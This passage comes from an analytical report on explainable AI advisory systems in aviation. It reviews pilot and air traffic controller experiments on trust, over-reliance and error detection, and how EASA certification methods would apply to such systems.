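| The group's, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner lacked a fact, pilots' agreement with it roughly doubled once they saw its reasons, although it should have stayed low. Their rankings also moved away from the group's. Ho and colleagues suggested that the reasons may have been too convincing. But neither change was statistically significant, and each figure in the last two rows is based on only about a dozen rankings. The group ranking also isn't an independent right answer, because the same pilots produced it.

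The pilots' confidence in their choices was high throughout. It did not differ significantly between the displays, or between problems where the planner had all the facts and problems where it didn't.

Ho and colleagues concluded that their results support showing the logic behind recommendations to help people trust automation appropriately. Trust in the planner rose, but the results do not show that it rose only where it was warranted.

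### Fewer checks on advice that was never wrong

Dao (2015) reported that pilots in an earlier NASA study of a recommender system had asked for better explanations. NASA's next experiment examined what pilots do when they get them. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues put 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station, where each had to divert six aircraft at a time under time pressure. A newer system recommended an airport for each aircraft, using the same planner and the same three levels of explanation as in the earlier study.

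The best option had at least an 80% chance of a landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and between a 40% and 65% chance for the other half. The recommendation was always the option the planner rated best, so the experiment included no deliberately wrong advice.

Trust again rose with the amount of explanation, while the pilots checked less. When the display gave no estimate of the chance of success, they opened the airport's weather report or approach chart for 61% to 65% of the recommendations. When it showed a high chance of success, whether or not it also gave reasons, they did so for 28% to 34%. They also looked at other airports about half as often, in 37% or 38% of cases instead of 74%.

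The verbal reasons made almost no difference to how often the pilots checked. A percentage had the same effect without them, even though it included no information about the weather or the runway that the pilots could have used to verify it. If a percentage can halve the number of checks, its calibration matters as much for safety as the recommendation itself.

Less checking saves time when the advice is sound. But if the planner used an outdated weather report and still displayed an estimate of 95%, pilots who behaved as they did in the experiment would check about 30 of 100 such recommendations, compared with more than 60 if they saw no estimate. The experiment cannot show how many errors those checks would catch.

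The pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the display and the risk. Sadler and colleagues wrote in their abstract that agreement increased with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Even a clear increase would have been weak evidence of better judgement, because the recommendations were always right by the system's own measure.

### The recommendation to land at Hanover

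The most informative test so far of how pilots respond to wrong advice is *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a diversion study with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers, and the median experience was 2,500 flight hours. The researchers built a simulated Airbus A320 cockpit with a diversion adviser on a tablet.

Each pilot used one of four versions, with eight pilots per version. The baseline showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying times and fuel on arrival. The recommendation version also sorted the table and marked up to three airports as recommended. It highlighted criteria in yellow or red when an airport barely met or failed them.

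The third version, called continuous support, showed the table and highlights during normal flight so that pilots could follow conditions around them before anything went wrong. It adjusted the highlights to the type of emergency once one occurred, but never recommended an airport. The fourth version combined continuous support in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

All the pilots faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, then a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and finally the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing. In the last scenario, the adviser recommended Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, but did not account for how full Hanover would get as other Hamburg-bound flights diverted too. Four pilots who had discussed the scenario before the experiment raised this problem unprompted.

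Zhang and colleagues counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic as over-reliance. They told pilots who asked about the traffic that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Chose another airport for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
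| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The difference between six and one is statistically significant in Zhang and colleagues' one-sided test (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain. The estimate is a sixfold increase in over-reliance, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from slightly below 1 to 39.

The middle column is a stricter measure, because a pilot who prefers Berlin for its location hasn't detected anything wrong with Hanover. Five of the eight baseline pilots rejected Hanover because of traffic, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations. The same one-sided test gives p = 0.16, so the difference could easily be chance.

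The researchers had told the pilots in advance that the adviser based its advice only on the information in the table. In EASA's terms, the pilots had a latent explanation of the system's limits. Six of the eight pilots in the recommendation group still overlooked a factor that wasn't in the table.

The highlights caused a separate problem. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the adviser marked this in red. Many pilots considered the wetness unimportant but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made them look at Hanover instead. The red mark could have satisfied EXP-17 on validity, because it accurately reported how the adviser had assessed the runway, but it still pushed pilots towards the worse airport.

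In the first two scenarios, where the adviser's choice was reasonable, recommendations hardly affected which airport pilots chose. All eight pilots given recommendations alone chose the recommended airport each time, as did seven of the eight baseline pilots, who saw none. The large difference in choices appeared only when the advice was bad.

In the engine failure scenario, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the baseline. The smallest gain, from recommendations alone, was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In the airport closure scenario, which had no time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

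The experiment doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because every recommendation came with highlights. The ranking also came from a hand-tuned formula rather than a trained network, and each pilot worked alone. All the pilots saw the bad recommendation last, after two reasonable ones. That order is realistic for a system that usually works, but it may have made the pilots over-rely on the bad recommendation more than if they had seen it first.

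### European trials of cockpit assistants

The EU project HAIKU includes a flight-deck assistant for startle, the sudden reaction to an unexpected and possibly threatening event (Linköping University, *HAIKU*). It also includes an assistant for diversions, which dos Reis, Hentati and colleagues (2024) presented as work in progress. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, records a first validation session for all the project's use cases, but a validation of the explanations for only one.

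Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, tested an assistant for startled pilots in an A320 simulator. A slowly pulsing green light guided the pilot's breathing, a wrist device simulated a calm heartbeat, and coloured boxes drew attention to instruments the pilot had not looked at recently. The startle detector didn't exist yet, so an experimenter played its role. Five pilots flew an approach interrupted by a lightning strike, and three of them also flew a take-off in which the cargo shifted.

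The pilots liked the assistant and thought it helped them keep track of the situation. One pilot noticed a change of speed only when a box appeared around it. But the pilots were unsure whether the assistant reduced the harmful effects of startle, and nobody flew the scenarios without it for comparison.

A tablet showed the pilot's heart rate and a situation awareness score, and was also meant to explain why the assistant had activated. One pilot looked at the physiological display early in the exercise but stopped once the support began. The others reported that they didn't look at the tablet at all during the exercises because they were busy flying. Only a handful of pilots took part, but their reports suggest that if an applicant puts explanations on a separate screen, pilots may not look at them.

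The eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot was looking at an instrument, so the red box stayed on. This confused the pilots, but they could recognise the error because they knew where they were looking. A pilot has no such direct way to tell that a recommendation omits the traffic at Hanover.

According to Würfel (2024), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been developing its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System since 2021, initially focusing on explanations for airline pilots. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* reports four requirements for such explanations, based on a study with airline pilots. In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, Djartov reports that pilots received the system well and found it helpful, and that larger studies are to follow.

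DLR also compared versions with different amounts of explanation. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), the group with more detail gave higher ratings in the second session for whether the information was sufficient to trust the system adequately. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) found that more transparency did not necessarily increase trust but helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate.

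This second result is closer to what EASA should want than the rising trust in the NASA studies. However, the abstract doesn't mention any wrong advice, and a pilot who feels her trust is appropriate may be mistaken. A direct test would be to give pilots ten recommendations, two of them wrong, and see whether they trust those two less.

Two larger trials followed the NASA experiments in 2025. In June and July, DLR (2025) tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots as part of the European project DARWIN. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA, a digital assistant from the project JARVIS, that autumn. One of DLR's questions was how much information pilots need about the AI to build sufficient trust, but a study that treats trust as the goal could count over-reliance as a success. It would be more useful to ask how much information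 pilots need to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### Which outcomes the studies measured

| Study | Liking or trust | Understanding | Decision quality | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Questionnaire | Pilots' own account | Agreement with planner and group | Tested: the planner lacked a fact |
| Sadler and colleagues | Questionnaire | Not tested | Agreement with planner | Not tested |
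| Zhang and colleagues | Interviews | Thinking aloud and interviews | Airport chosen and time taken | Tested: the adviser ignored traffic |
| Duchevet and colleagues | Questionnaire and interviews | Pilots' own account | Pilots' own account | Not tested |

None of the four studies tested pilots' understanding by asking them to predict what the system would do. A researcher could, for example, ask what the diversion adviser would recommend if the road to the hospital closed, then compare the pilot's answer with the adviser's actual output. A pilot who says she understands the system but gets most of these predictions wrong will have trouble judging when to doubt it.

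In both studies with wrong advice, the system had left something out. Neither study tested a false fact, such as a wrong wind reading, or a calculation error. Explanations may work better against such errors, because a pilot can compare a displayed wind of five knots with the airport's report of thirty. When the system omits traffic, nothing on the display looks wrong. The poor results with omissions therefore don't show whether explanations help pilots catch errors in general.

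### What a wider review adds

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. They found a promising effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. The effects varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

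Only two of the 17 experiments concerned civil aviation. Nine were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops, and the other six involved cars, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics. The review covers work published up to the start of January 2021 and excludes technical reports, so it could not include Ho and colleagues' report for the US Air Force or the German diversion study.

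These counts classify experiments by the field they simulated, not by the participants' occupation. A laboratory can run a drone task with people who have never flown a drone. The review's criteria specified "users in the safety critical domain", but the share of drone experiments does not show how many participants were trained operators.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports a later maritime experiment in which 34 professional navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. This supports the general case for transparency among trained operators, though a ship's navigator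 usually has more time than a pilot on approach.

Better average performance can also hide worse detection of errors. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right. Without explanations, operators accept 85% of the right proposals and reject 70% of the wrong ones, so they respond correctly to about 84. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right proposals but reject only 40% of the wrong ones. They now respond correctly to about 90, even though they accept six wrong proposals instead of three. A review that will inform cockpit rules should report separately how often operators accept right proposals and how often they reject wrong ones.

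### Should the system inform the pilot or advise her?

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots who see a recommendation first tend to start from the answer and look for objections. Those who have been following conditions at the surrounding airports can form their own plan and use the recommendation to confirm or challenge it. On this view, it is more useful to help pilots follow those conditions before a recommendation appears than to attach better reasons to the recommendation.

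The pilots' comments support this. Thirty of the 32 said the system's greatest benefit was the quick overview of information. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. An earlier study of two prototypes, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), found that pilots did not want to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system. The 14 airline pilots who tested a virtual co-pilot in DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) similarly wanted a system that prepares and displays the information they need.

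The behavioural evidence is weaker. Half of the pilots with continuous support still chose Hanover without considering traffic. Three pilots were over-reliant with the combined version, compared with six with recommendations alone, but the one-sided test also gives p = 0.16 for this difference. An experiment would need roughly 25 to 30 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

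In the recommendation group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic were among the three who had ignored the recommendations and reasoned for themselves. This fits the theory, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely both to ignore a recommendation and to think of traffic. Continuous support was also less useful after an interruption, because pilots who spent several minutes handling the failed engine were no longer at the position they had planned for.

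Relying on the pilot's own reasoning works only if that reasoning is sound. In a 2013 NASA simulation described by Ho and colleagues, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who chose poorly for this reason tended to crash. In very bad weather, the planner's recommendations generally led to quicker and better decisions. A damaged aircraft may handle in ways no pilot has experienced, and a computer can calculate the effect of a crosswind on it more accurately than the pilot can guess. But the pilot is more likely to know about the traffic at Hanover or a passenger's condition. A sensible advisory system would therefore recommend more firmly where the answer depends on calculation and leave more to the pilot where it depends on context.

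The red mark on Berlin's runway influenced pilots even though it came with no recommendation. EASA should therefore apply at least its objectives on relevance and validity (EXP-12 and EXP-17) to highlights that steer a choice, even if a display of highlights counts as Level 1A.

EXP-12 could also require the system to show which important factors it has not considered. The general warning before the German experiment wasn't enough, so this information should probably appear with the recommendation, for example "Traffic at Hanover not checked". These studies did not test whether such a line would work. It would cover only omissions the designers had foreseen, and pilots may stop reading it if it appears on every flight.

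EXP-15, on timing, could require useful information during normal flight, before there is any decision to explain. EXP-16 gives users more detail on request but no way to change the criteria behind a recommendation. In the German experiment, some pilots relaxed a criterion to see whether their preferred airport would come first. One pilot couldn't get the system to recommend his choice, so he reconsidered his plan. Being able to change the criteria would help pilots test a recommendation, but they could also adjust the criteria until the system recommended what they already wanted.

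Several pilots suggested that the system hide its recommendation until they had made their own decision. One compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak first, so that the captain's opinion doesn't influence the answer. Experiments in other fields have found that such delays reduce over-reliance but users dislike them. When only three minutes remain before the turn to Birch, the adviser should show its recommendation at once. The captain's best protection against over-reliance would then be a plan she had already made in cruise.

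## What do experiments with air traffic controllers show?

Controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft on every shift and develop their own ways of doing it, which a system's advice can contradict. Few pilots have such fixed habits for diversions, because they seldom divert. Experiments with controllers have therefore varied both how much the system explains its advice and how closely the advice resembles what the controller would have done without it.

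### How controllers resolve a conflict, and why they differ

In en-route airspace, controllers normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if their projected paths would break both limits at once. The controller can resolve the conflict by changing the heading, altitude or speed of one or both aircraft, and must later return them to their routes.

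In an invented example, two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet and 450 knots. A is heading east (090) and B north (360). Each is 45 miles from the point where their routes cross, so they would reach it together in six minutes. They would lose separation after 5 minutes and 32 seconds.

Nothing in the geometry favours one solution. The controller could turn A right to pass behind B, turn B left to pass behind A, send either of them in front, turn both a little, or climb one. If she turns A by an angle θ, the closest distance between the two aircraft will be

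$$d=R\,\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

where *R* is the distance between them when A turns, here 63.6 miles. The angle is halved because, at equal speeds, a turn by one aircraft changes the direction of their relative motion by half as much. A 10-degree turn gives 5.5 miles and costs A about 10 seconds of flying time, if it returns to its route at the same angle. A 15-degree turn gives 8.3 miles and costs about 22 seconds. Both are legal, and controllers can reasonably disagree about whether another 2.8 miles is worth 12 seconds.

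Controllers disagree about how to resolve the same conflict. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees the same conflict between two aircraft crossing at right angles four times, hidden among other scenarios. Seven consistently turned one aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned one in front, and three used each solution twice.

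### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's way of solving problems appears to match that of its user. Because software that imitates an individual controller is hard to build, *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) tested the idea with controllers' recorded solutions instead. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. A few weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with the airspace rotated and the waypoints renamed, and an "automation advisory" suggested a solution. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half used a colleague's different solution.

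The controllers accepted 75.0% of the 256 solutions that were their own and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They took 4.9 seconds on average to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. They told Westin afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, although the suggestions came from the same sources. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice.

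Westin also varied what happened if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds. In some runs the suggestion lapsed, and in others it took effect, much as the Level 2 version of the diversion adviser loads a route unless somebody objects. The choice of default made no detectable difference, but controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so we can learn little from the result about controllers who are busy elsewhere, for whom the default matters most.

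The simulation ran at four times normal speed, and every aircraft stayed at one altitude. Westin had told the controllers that each suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Controllers who rejected a suggestion were therefore expressing a preference, not catching an error.

The Swedish sessions were partly meant to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions. Inconsistency is one plausible reason, since the three controllers changed their approach from one repetition to the next. Another possible reason was a bias against machines. Westin and colleagues told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a human and others from automation, but the controllers accepted 19 of the 20, so the results could show little about whether the label mattered. Some controllers admitted that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

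The third possibility was a poor display. Nine trainees used two versions of the display, one of which showed in more detail how surrounding traffic limited an aircraft's options. The trainees found the reasons for a suggestion easier to understand with the more detailed version, but they did not accept more suggestions. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their style and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

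### MAHALO varied the match and the explanation together

MAHALO, a project in the EU's air traffic research programme SESAR, tested both factors in one experiment. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

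The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice followed the individual controller's earlier solutions, group advice followed those of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice was based on neither. The researchers wanted to train a network on each controller's data but had too little, so they derived the personal advice from patterns in six solutions per conflict.

The display also had three versions. The simplest showed a line in the advised direction. The second added a solution space diagram, which marks in red the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added, in text, the separation distance the advice was meant to achieve. Each controller faced each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and display.

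| Simulation and angle between the aircraft | How controllers' agreement with the advice differed |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Higher for optimised than for personal or group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference; more explanation raised agreement with group advice and lowered it with the other two |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Higher for personal and optimised than for group advice |
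| Sweden, 134 degrees | Higher for personal and group than for optimised advice |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but optimised advice did better in one of the Italian conflicts. More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, and what trend there was pointed towards lower acceptance.

The results were mixed partly because the "optimised" advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came early and aimed for about 7 miles of separation, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10. Controllers tended to respond better when the target separation was close to the one they normally used. The fullest display included text showing controllers how far the advice was from what they wanted. In one Italian conflict with this display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the target typically left the advised distance unchanged, whereas the others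 changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

This pattern makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Westin and colleagues list 11 significant differences between the two groups. If they compared all seven of their measures in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance alone.

The explanations may also have added little because the controllers already understood the advice. Even with only a line on the screen, the Swedish controllers mostly rated their understanding of personal advice at 5 or 6 on a six-point scale. An experienced controller who sees one of two converging aircraft turn behind the other hardly needs to be told why.

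### What controllers made of heat maps, storyboards and tables

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, tested explanations that showed more of the system's search. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate solutions over many rounds and keeps mostly the best. They showed its proposals in three forms to eleven experts, most of them instructors, and ten students about to finish training.

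The "black box" display showed the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would run into a conflict. The storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures. It could also include an alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if she waited. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would choose.

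The participants found the black box easier to understand than the storyboard, and more acceptable than both the storyboard and the heat map. All 11 experts preferred it, mainly because they said it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Brain recordings suggested that experts' immediate reaction was most favourable to the storyboard, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

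The black box already showed the turning points and the minimum distance, which are what a controller needs to check the result, so the experts' preference doesn't mean they wanted no explanation. It left out the other options the algorithm had tried. The experts had found a more serious problem with the algorithm itself, which none of the three displays could correct. It tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would spread the delay so that no single flight was delayed too much.

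The students who liked the heat map said it let them work out their own solution, including one that avoided bad weather that the algorithm had no data on. Pilots in the German diversion study similarly preferred information to recommendations. However, the heat map covered other information on the radar screen, which participants considered a possible safety problem.

Spanish controllers tried the prototype from TAPAS, a third SESAR project, over three days. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that they connected it to the platform controllers use in Spain and simulated two busy sectors above Madrid. The software looked ten minutes ahead and proposed instructions in a table. The researchers collected opinions and observations but don't state how many controllers took part.

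The controllers wanted only the two callsigns, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its route. They preferred to see one solution by default and others on request. They found the tool much more useful after the researchers moved it from a second screen onto the radar display. They tended to accept solutions that worked even when they would have chosen differently.

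In a separate exercise, staff who balance traffic against capacity a day ahead had time to study a decision tree and a step-by-step history of the solution. They still thought that much of this detail belonged in training and certification. They pointed out that they already rely on a delay-allocation algorithm because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works. That attitude is reasonable when a bad answer causes delays, but it gives little support for hiding the reasons when two aircraft are five minutes apart.

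### What a controller could check in the time available

Suppose a system advises the controller to turn A right by 10 degrees. The table shows how quickly her options shrink if she waits.

| Time until A and B lose separation | Distance between them | Smallest turn by A that keeps 5 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 32 s | 63.6 miles | 9 degrees |
| 2 min 32 s | 31.8 miles | 18 degrees |
| 60 s | 15.6 miles | 37 degrees |
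| 30 s | 10.3 miles | 58 degrees |

The last two rows correspond to the amber and red warnings in the Swedish simulator. The figures assume that A turns instantly. In fact, an airliner at this speed, banked at 25 degrees, turns about 1.1 degrees a second, so a 58-degree turn would take more than 50 seconds. By the time the red warning appears, turning A alone can no longer keep the two aircraft apart.

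The advice expires quickly, even though there seems to be plenty of time at the start. If the controller spends 15 seconds checking it, the 10-degree turn still gives 5.3 miles of separation. After 30 seconds it gives 5.1 miles, and after 60 seconds only 4.6. A controller who studied an explanation for the full minute allowed in ARTIMATION would then issue an instruction that breaks the limit. She may also have a dozen other aircraft to watch, so 15 seconds is a realistic time for checking the advice.

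In that time she can check that the right aircraft is turning in a sensible direction, compare the passing distance with her own minimum, and look for a third aircraft on A's new path. A single line on the radar display would cover the first two checks:

> **A right heading 100.** Passes 5.5 NM from B. Issue within 35 s. Resume route after 6 min.

Nearly all of this comes from the list of items the Spanish controllers wanted. The useful part of the storyboard's limit solution is the deadline, which can be given without pictures.

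The solution space diagram suits the third check best. For A at its present speed, it would show a red band from heading 081 to 099 because of B, with the advised heading just outside. If a third aircraft, C, blocked headings 100 to 115, a second band would cover the advised heading, and the controller would see the mistake at a glance. This works only if the diagram includes every aircraft nearby, even one that the advising algorithm missed, so the diagram and the algorithm should not share the same list of traffic. A heat map could show the same thing but would hide more of the radar picture, and a storyboard suits the classroom better.

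### Warnings of go-arounds in the tower

A tower controller faces a different kind of conflict when an arriving aircraft goes around just after another has taken off, because the two may then be climbing close together. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes SafeOPS, a project on predicting such go-arounds. Controllers currently learn of a go-around from the pilot, the radar or the view outside. With a prediction, they could hold the departing aircraft on the ground.

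Go-arounds occur in about 3 of every 1,000 approaches in Europe, so false alarms would outnumber correct warnings here too. Suppose the model predicts 80% of go-arounds and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other approaches. In 1,000 approaches, the controller would receive about 22 warnings, two or three of them correct. If she delayed a departure by two minutes after each warning, the delays would total about 45 minutes. She would be ready for two or three go-arounds, but many go-arounds cause no difficulty even without a warning, because Beller and colleagues expect complications mainly in heavy traffic where the departure and go-around routes conflict. The tool would be most useful if it warned only in those conditions.

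The project used Shapley values to explain its predictions, some of which were for aircraft 2 miles from the runway. At 140 knots, an aircraft that close lands in 51 seconds. At that point, a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction is no use to the controller, though the words "speed high" might help her judge whether the warning is plausible.

### Is acceptance the right aim?

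Matching advice to a controller's habits has better support than explaining it as a way to raise acceptance. Matching raised acceptance by 18 percentage points at Shannon, while additional explanation did not clearly raise it in any of these studies. But the evidence for matching comes mainly from one experiment with 16 people, and MAHALO did not consistently reproduce the result.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, based on MAHALO and ARTIMATION, that automation is most beneficial when it conforms closely to the user and explains little. In their view, an effective system does not necessarily need to be transparent. MAHALO's mixed results do not support so strong a conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that the system is effective, but the controller has to find out whether that is true in each case.

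The wording used in the research encourages this assumption. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an account of MAHALO's first results, sorts systems by how transparent they are and whether they match the controller. It describes a matching system as "doing the right thing" and a non-matching one as "doing a strange thing". But a controller's habit can be wrong for today's traffic. Suppose she always turns the eastbound aircraft right by 15 degrees, and today C is in the way. A system that imitates her will propose the same turn, and she is likely to accept it quickly because it looks familiar. Under EASA's objective HF-05, collaborative systems should instead challenge a person who has settled on a poor plan.

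Westin warned that such systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. The Swedish study nonetheless suggested using this effect by having a new system imitate its user at first, then gradually move towards better solutions once she trusted it. An authority should be wary of that plan, because trust built on advice that resembled the controller's own solutions would give her little reason to trust advice that no longer did. The system's behaviour would also keep changing while she was learning to predict it.

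A system could make more modest use of what researchers know about controllers' habits. Hurter and colleagues cite a study of controllers in seven countries that identified 11 methods they would never use to resolve a conflict, such as relying on speed changes. A system could avoid these methods without copying any individual controller. It could also let controllers set their preferred separation distance within safe limits, which Cocchioni and colleagues consider the most suitable setting for personalisation. That would prevent disagreements over 12 seconds of flying time, but the system's advice about C could still differ from the controller's view.

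When the advice is better than the controller's usual solution, she needs to see how. An explanation such as "Saves 12 s, passes 2.8 NM closer" lets her decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Westin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from MAHALO's disappointing results. They argue that transparency should help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding may well lower acceptance. MAHALO's controllers seem to have wanted to make that judgement themselves, since CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that they were less keen to accept solutions without inspecting them first.

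TAPAS came closest to testing that judgement against bad advice. In some runs, the system malfunctioned while it was issuing instructions by itself, and the controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this of well-trained people, but the controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skill. The runs also do not show whether controllers would catch a single plausible heading that leads towards C.

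When to give advice depends on the same choice of aim. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving it before the controller has decided what to do. This should increase acceptance, because the controller doesn't yet have a plan to defend. Several pilots in the German study asked for the opposite order.

### What carries over to the flight deck

The findings on display design carry over best from controllers to pilots. Both groups ignored or disliked explanations on a second screen, wanted to know the consequences of a proposal more than how the algorithm worked, and had too little time during operation for long explanations. Both also knew about things the system had left out, such as fairness between flights or the traffic at Hanover.

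Strategic conformance carries over to the flight deck much less well. MAHALO could not collect enough examples to train personal models even with 36 practice conflicts per controller, and an airline pilot may divert only a few times in a career. Airlines also train pilots to follow common procedures so that any captain can fly with any first officer. Westin thought the flight deck might be better suited to uniform ways of working. The same concern arises in control centres, where a controller taking over a sector has to understand what the system has been doing for the previous controller.

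An explanation of one conflict takes a controller's attention away from other traffic, and the busier scenarios at Shannon had between 8 and 14 aircraft in the sector. A crew has a single aircraft and, in cruise, often several minutes to make a decision, so the full explanation of the diversion to Birch could be reasonable for them but far too long for a controller. Near the ground, though, the crew may have only 12 seconds, while a controller whose system looks ten minutes ahead usually has a few minutes before a conflict becomes urgent.

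Pilots and controllers also differ in their legal responsibility. The captain has the final decision on her aircraft and bears the consequences of accepting bad advice. A controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart but acts through pilots, who can refuse an instruction that would endanger their aircraft. Their ability to refuse is only a weak check on the system's advice about conflicts. A pilot told to turn right to heading 100 can see a thunderstorm in the way, but she has no full picture of the surrounding traffic and will normally assume that the controller has looked for C.

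## How is compliance tested before certification?

An applicant has to convince an authority that everyone who will use the system over the years can do so safely, including people who never took part in a trial, so a study reporting that most controllers liked a display is not enough. In 2007, EASA adopted a method for showing this for flight-deck equipment on large aeroplanes, known as AMC 25.1302. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* reproduces it next to the rule it supports, and the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) is the American counterpart. EASA wrote the method for conventional equipment, but an applicant with a diversion adviser would still start with it.

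### From a list of features to a certification plan

The applicant first lists the controls, information and system behaviour that the crew will deal with, then works out how each item changes the crew's tasks. With the diversion adviser, the crew would spend less time comparing airports and more time judging the system's comparison.

Next, the applicant rates the new features for integration, complexity and novelty. Integration is how much a feature depends on other systems, and it increases if the adviser can load a route into the flight management computer. Novelty includes new technology, unusual procedures, new ways of interacting, and new uses of existing equipment that change the crew's responsibilities. The applicant and EASA then agree which features need extra scrutiny.

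The complexity criterion suits machine learning least well, because the method assesses complexity from the crew's point of view, for example by counting the items on a display. A single line that recommends Birch is simple by that measure, even if a network with a million weights produced it. An applicant could call the adviser novel but simple, and EASA expects such a feature to need less rigorous scrutiny than one that is both novel and complex. EASA should not accept that description, because the crew have to judge behaviour that the short line doesn't show.

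The applicant then lists the requirements that apply and proposes a means of compliance for each. EASA's text refers to six general means but lists five. Another paragraph mentions demonstrations, which may be the sixth.

| Means | Possible use for the diversion adviser | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | The screen's buttons match those of an approved system | Features approved separately may clash on one flight deck |
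| Design description | Drawings show that the age of the weather report is always on the display | Drawings don't show whether pilots notice it |
| Calculation or analysis | A geometric model shows that both pilots can see and reach the screen | The applicant may have to validate the method |
| Evaluation | Pilots try a prototype in a simulator and find confusing wording | The prototype may differ from the final product |
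| Test | Crews use the final product, with EASA present | In flight, testers have little control over the conditions |

Showing compliance by similarity requires comparing the systems' logic as well as their physical features. Even if the airline already used a conventional diversion page with the same layout, the new page would differ in logic because a network replaces the published formula.

Tests differ from evaluations mainly in requiring conformity, the official verification that the product matches the approved design. EASA generally doesn't attend evaluations. For a learned system, conformity should cover the exact trained weights. If the developers retrain the network after the last evaluation, the pilots will have evaluated a different system from the one tested, even though the screen looks the same.

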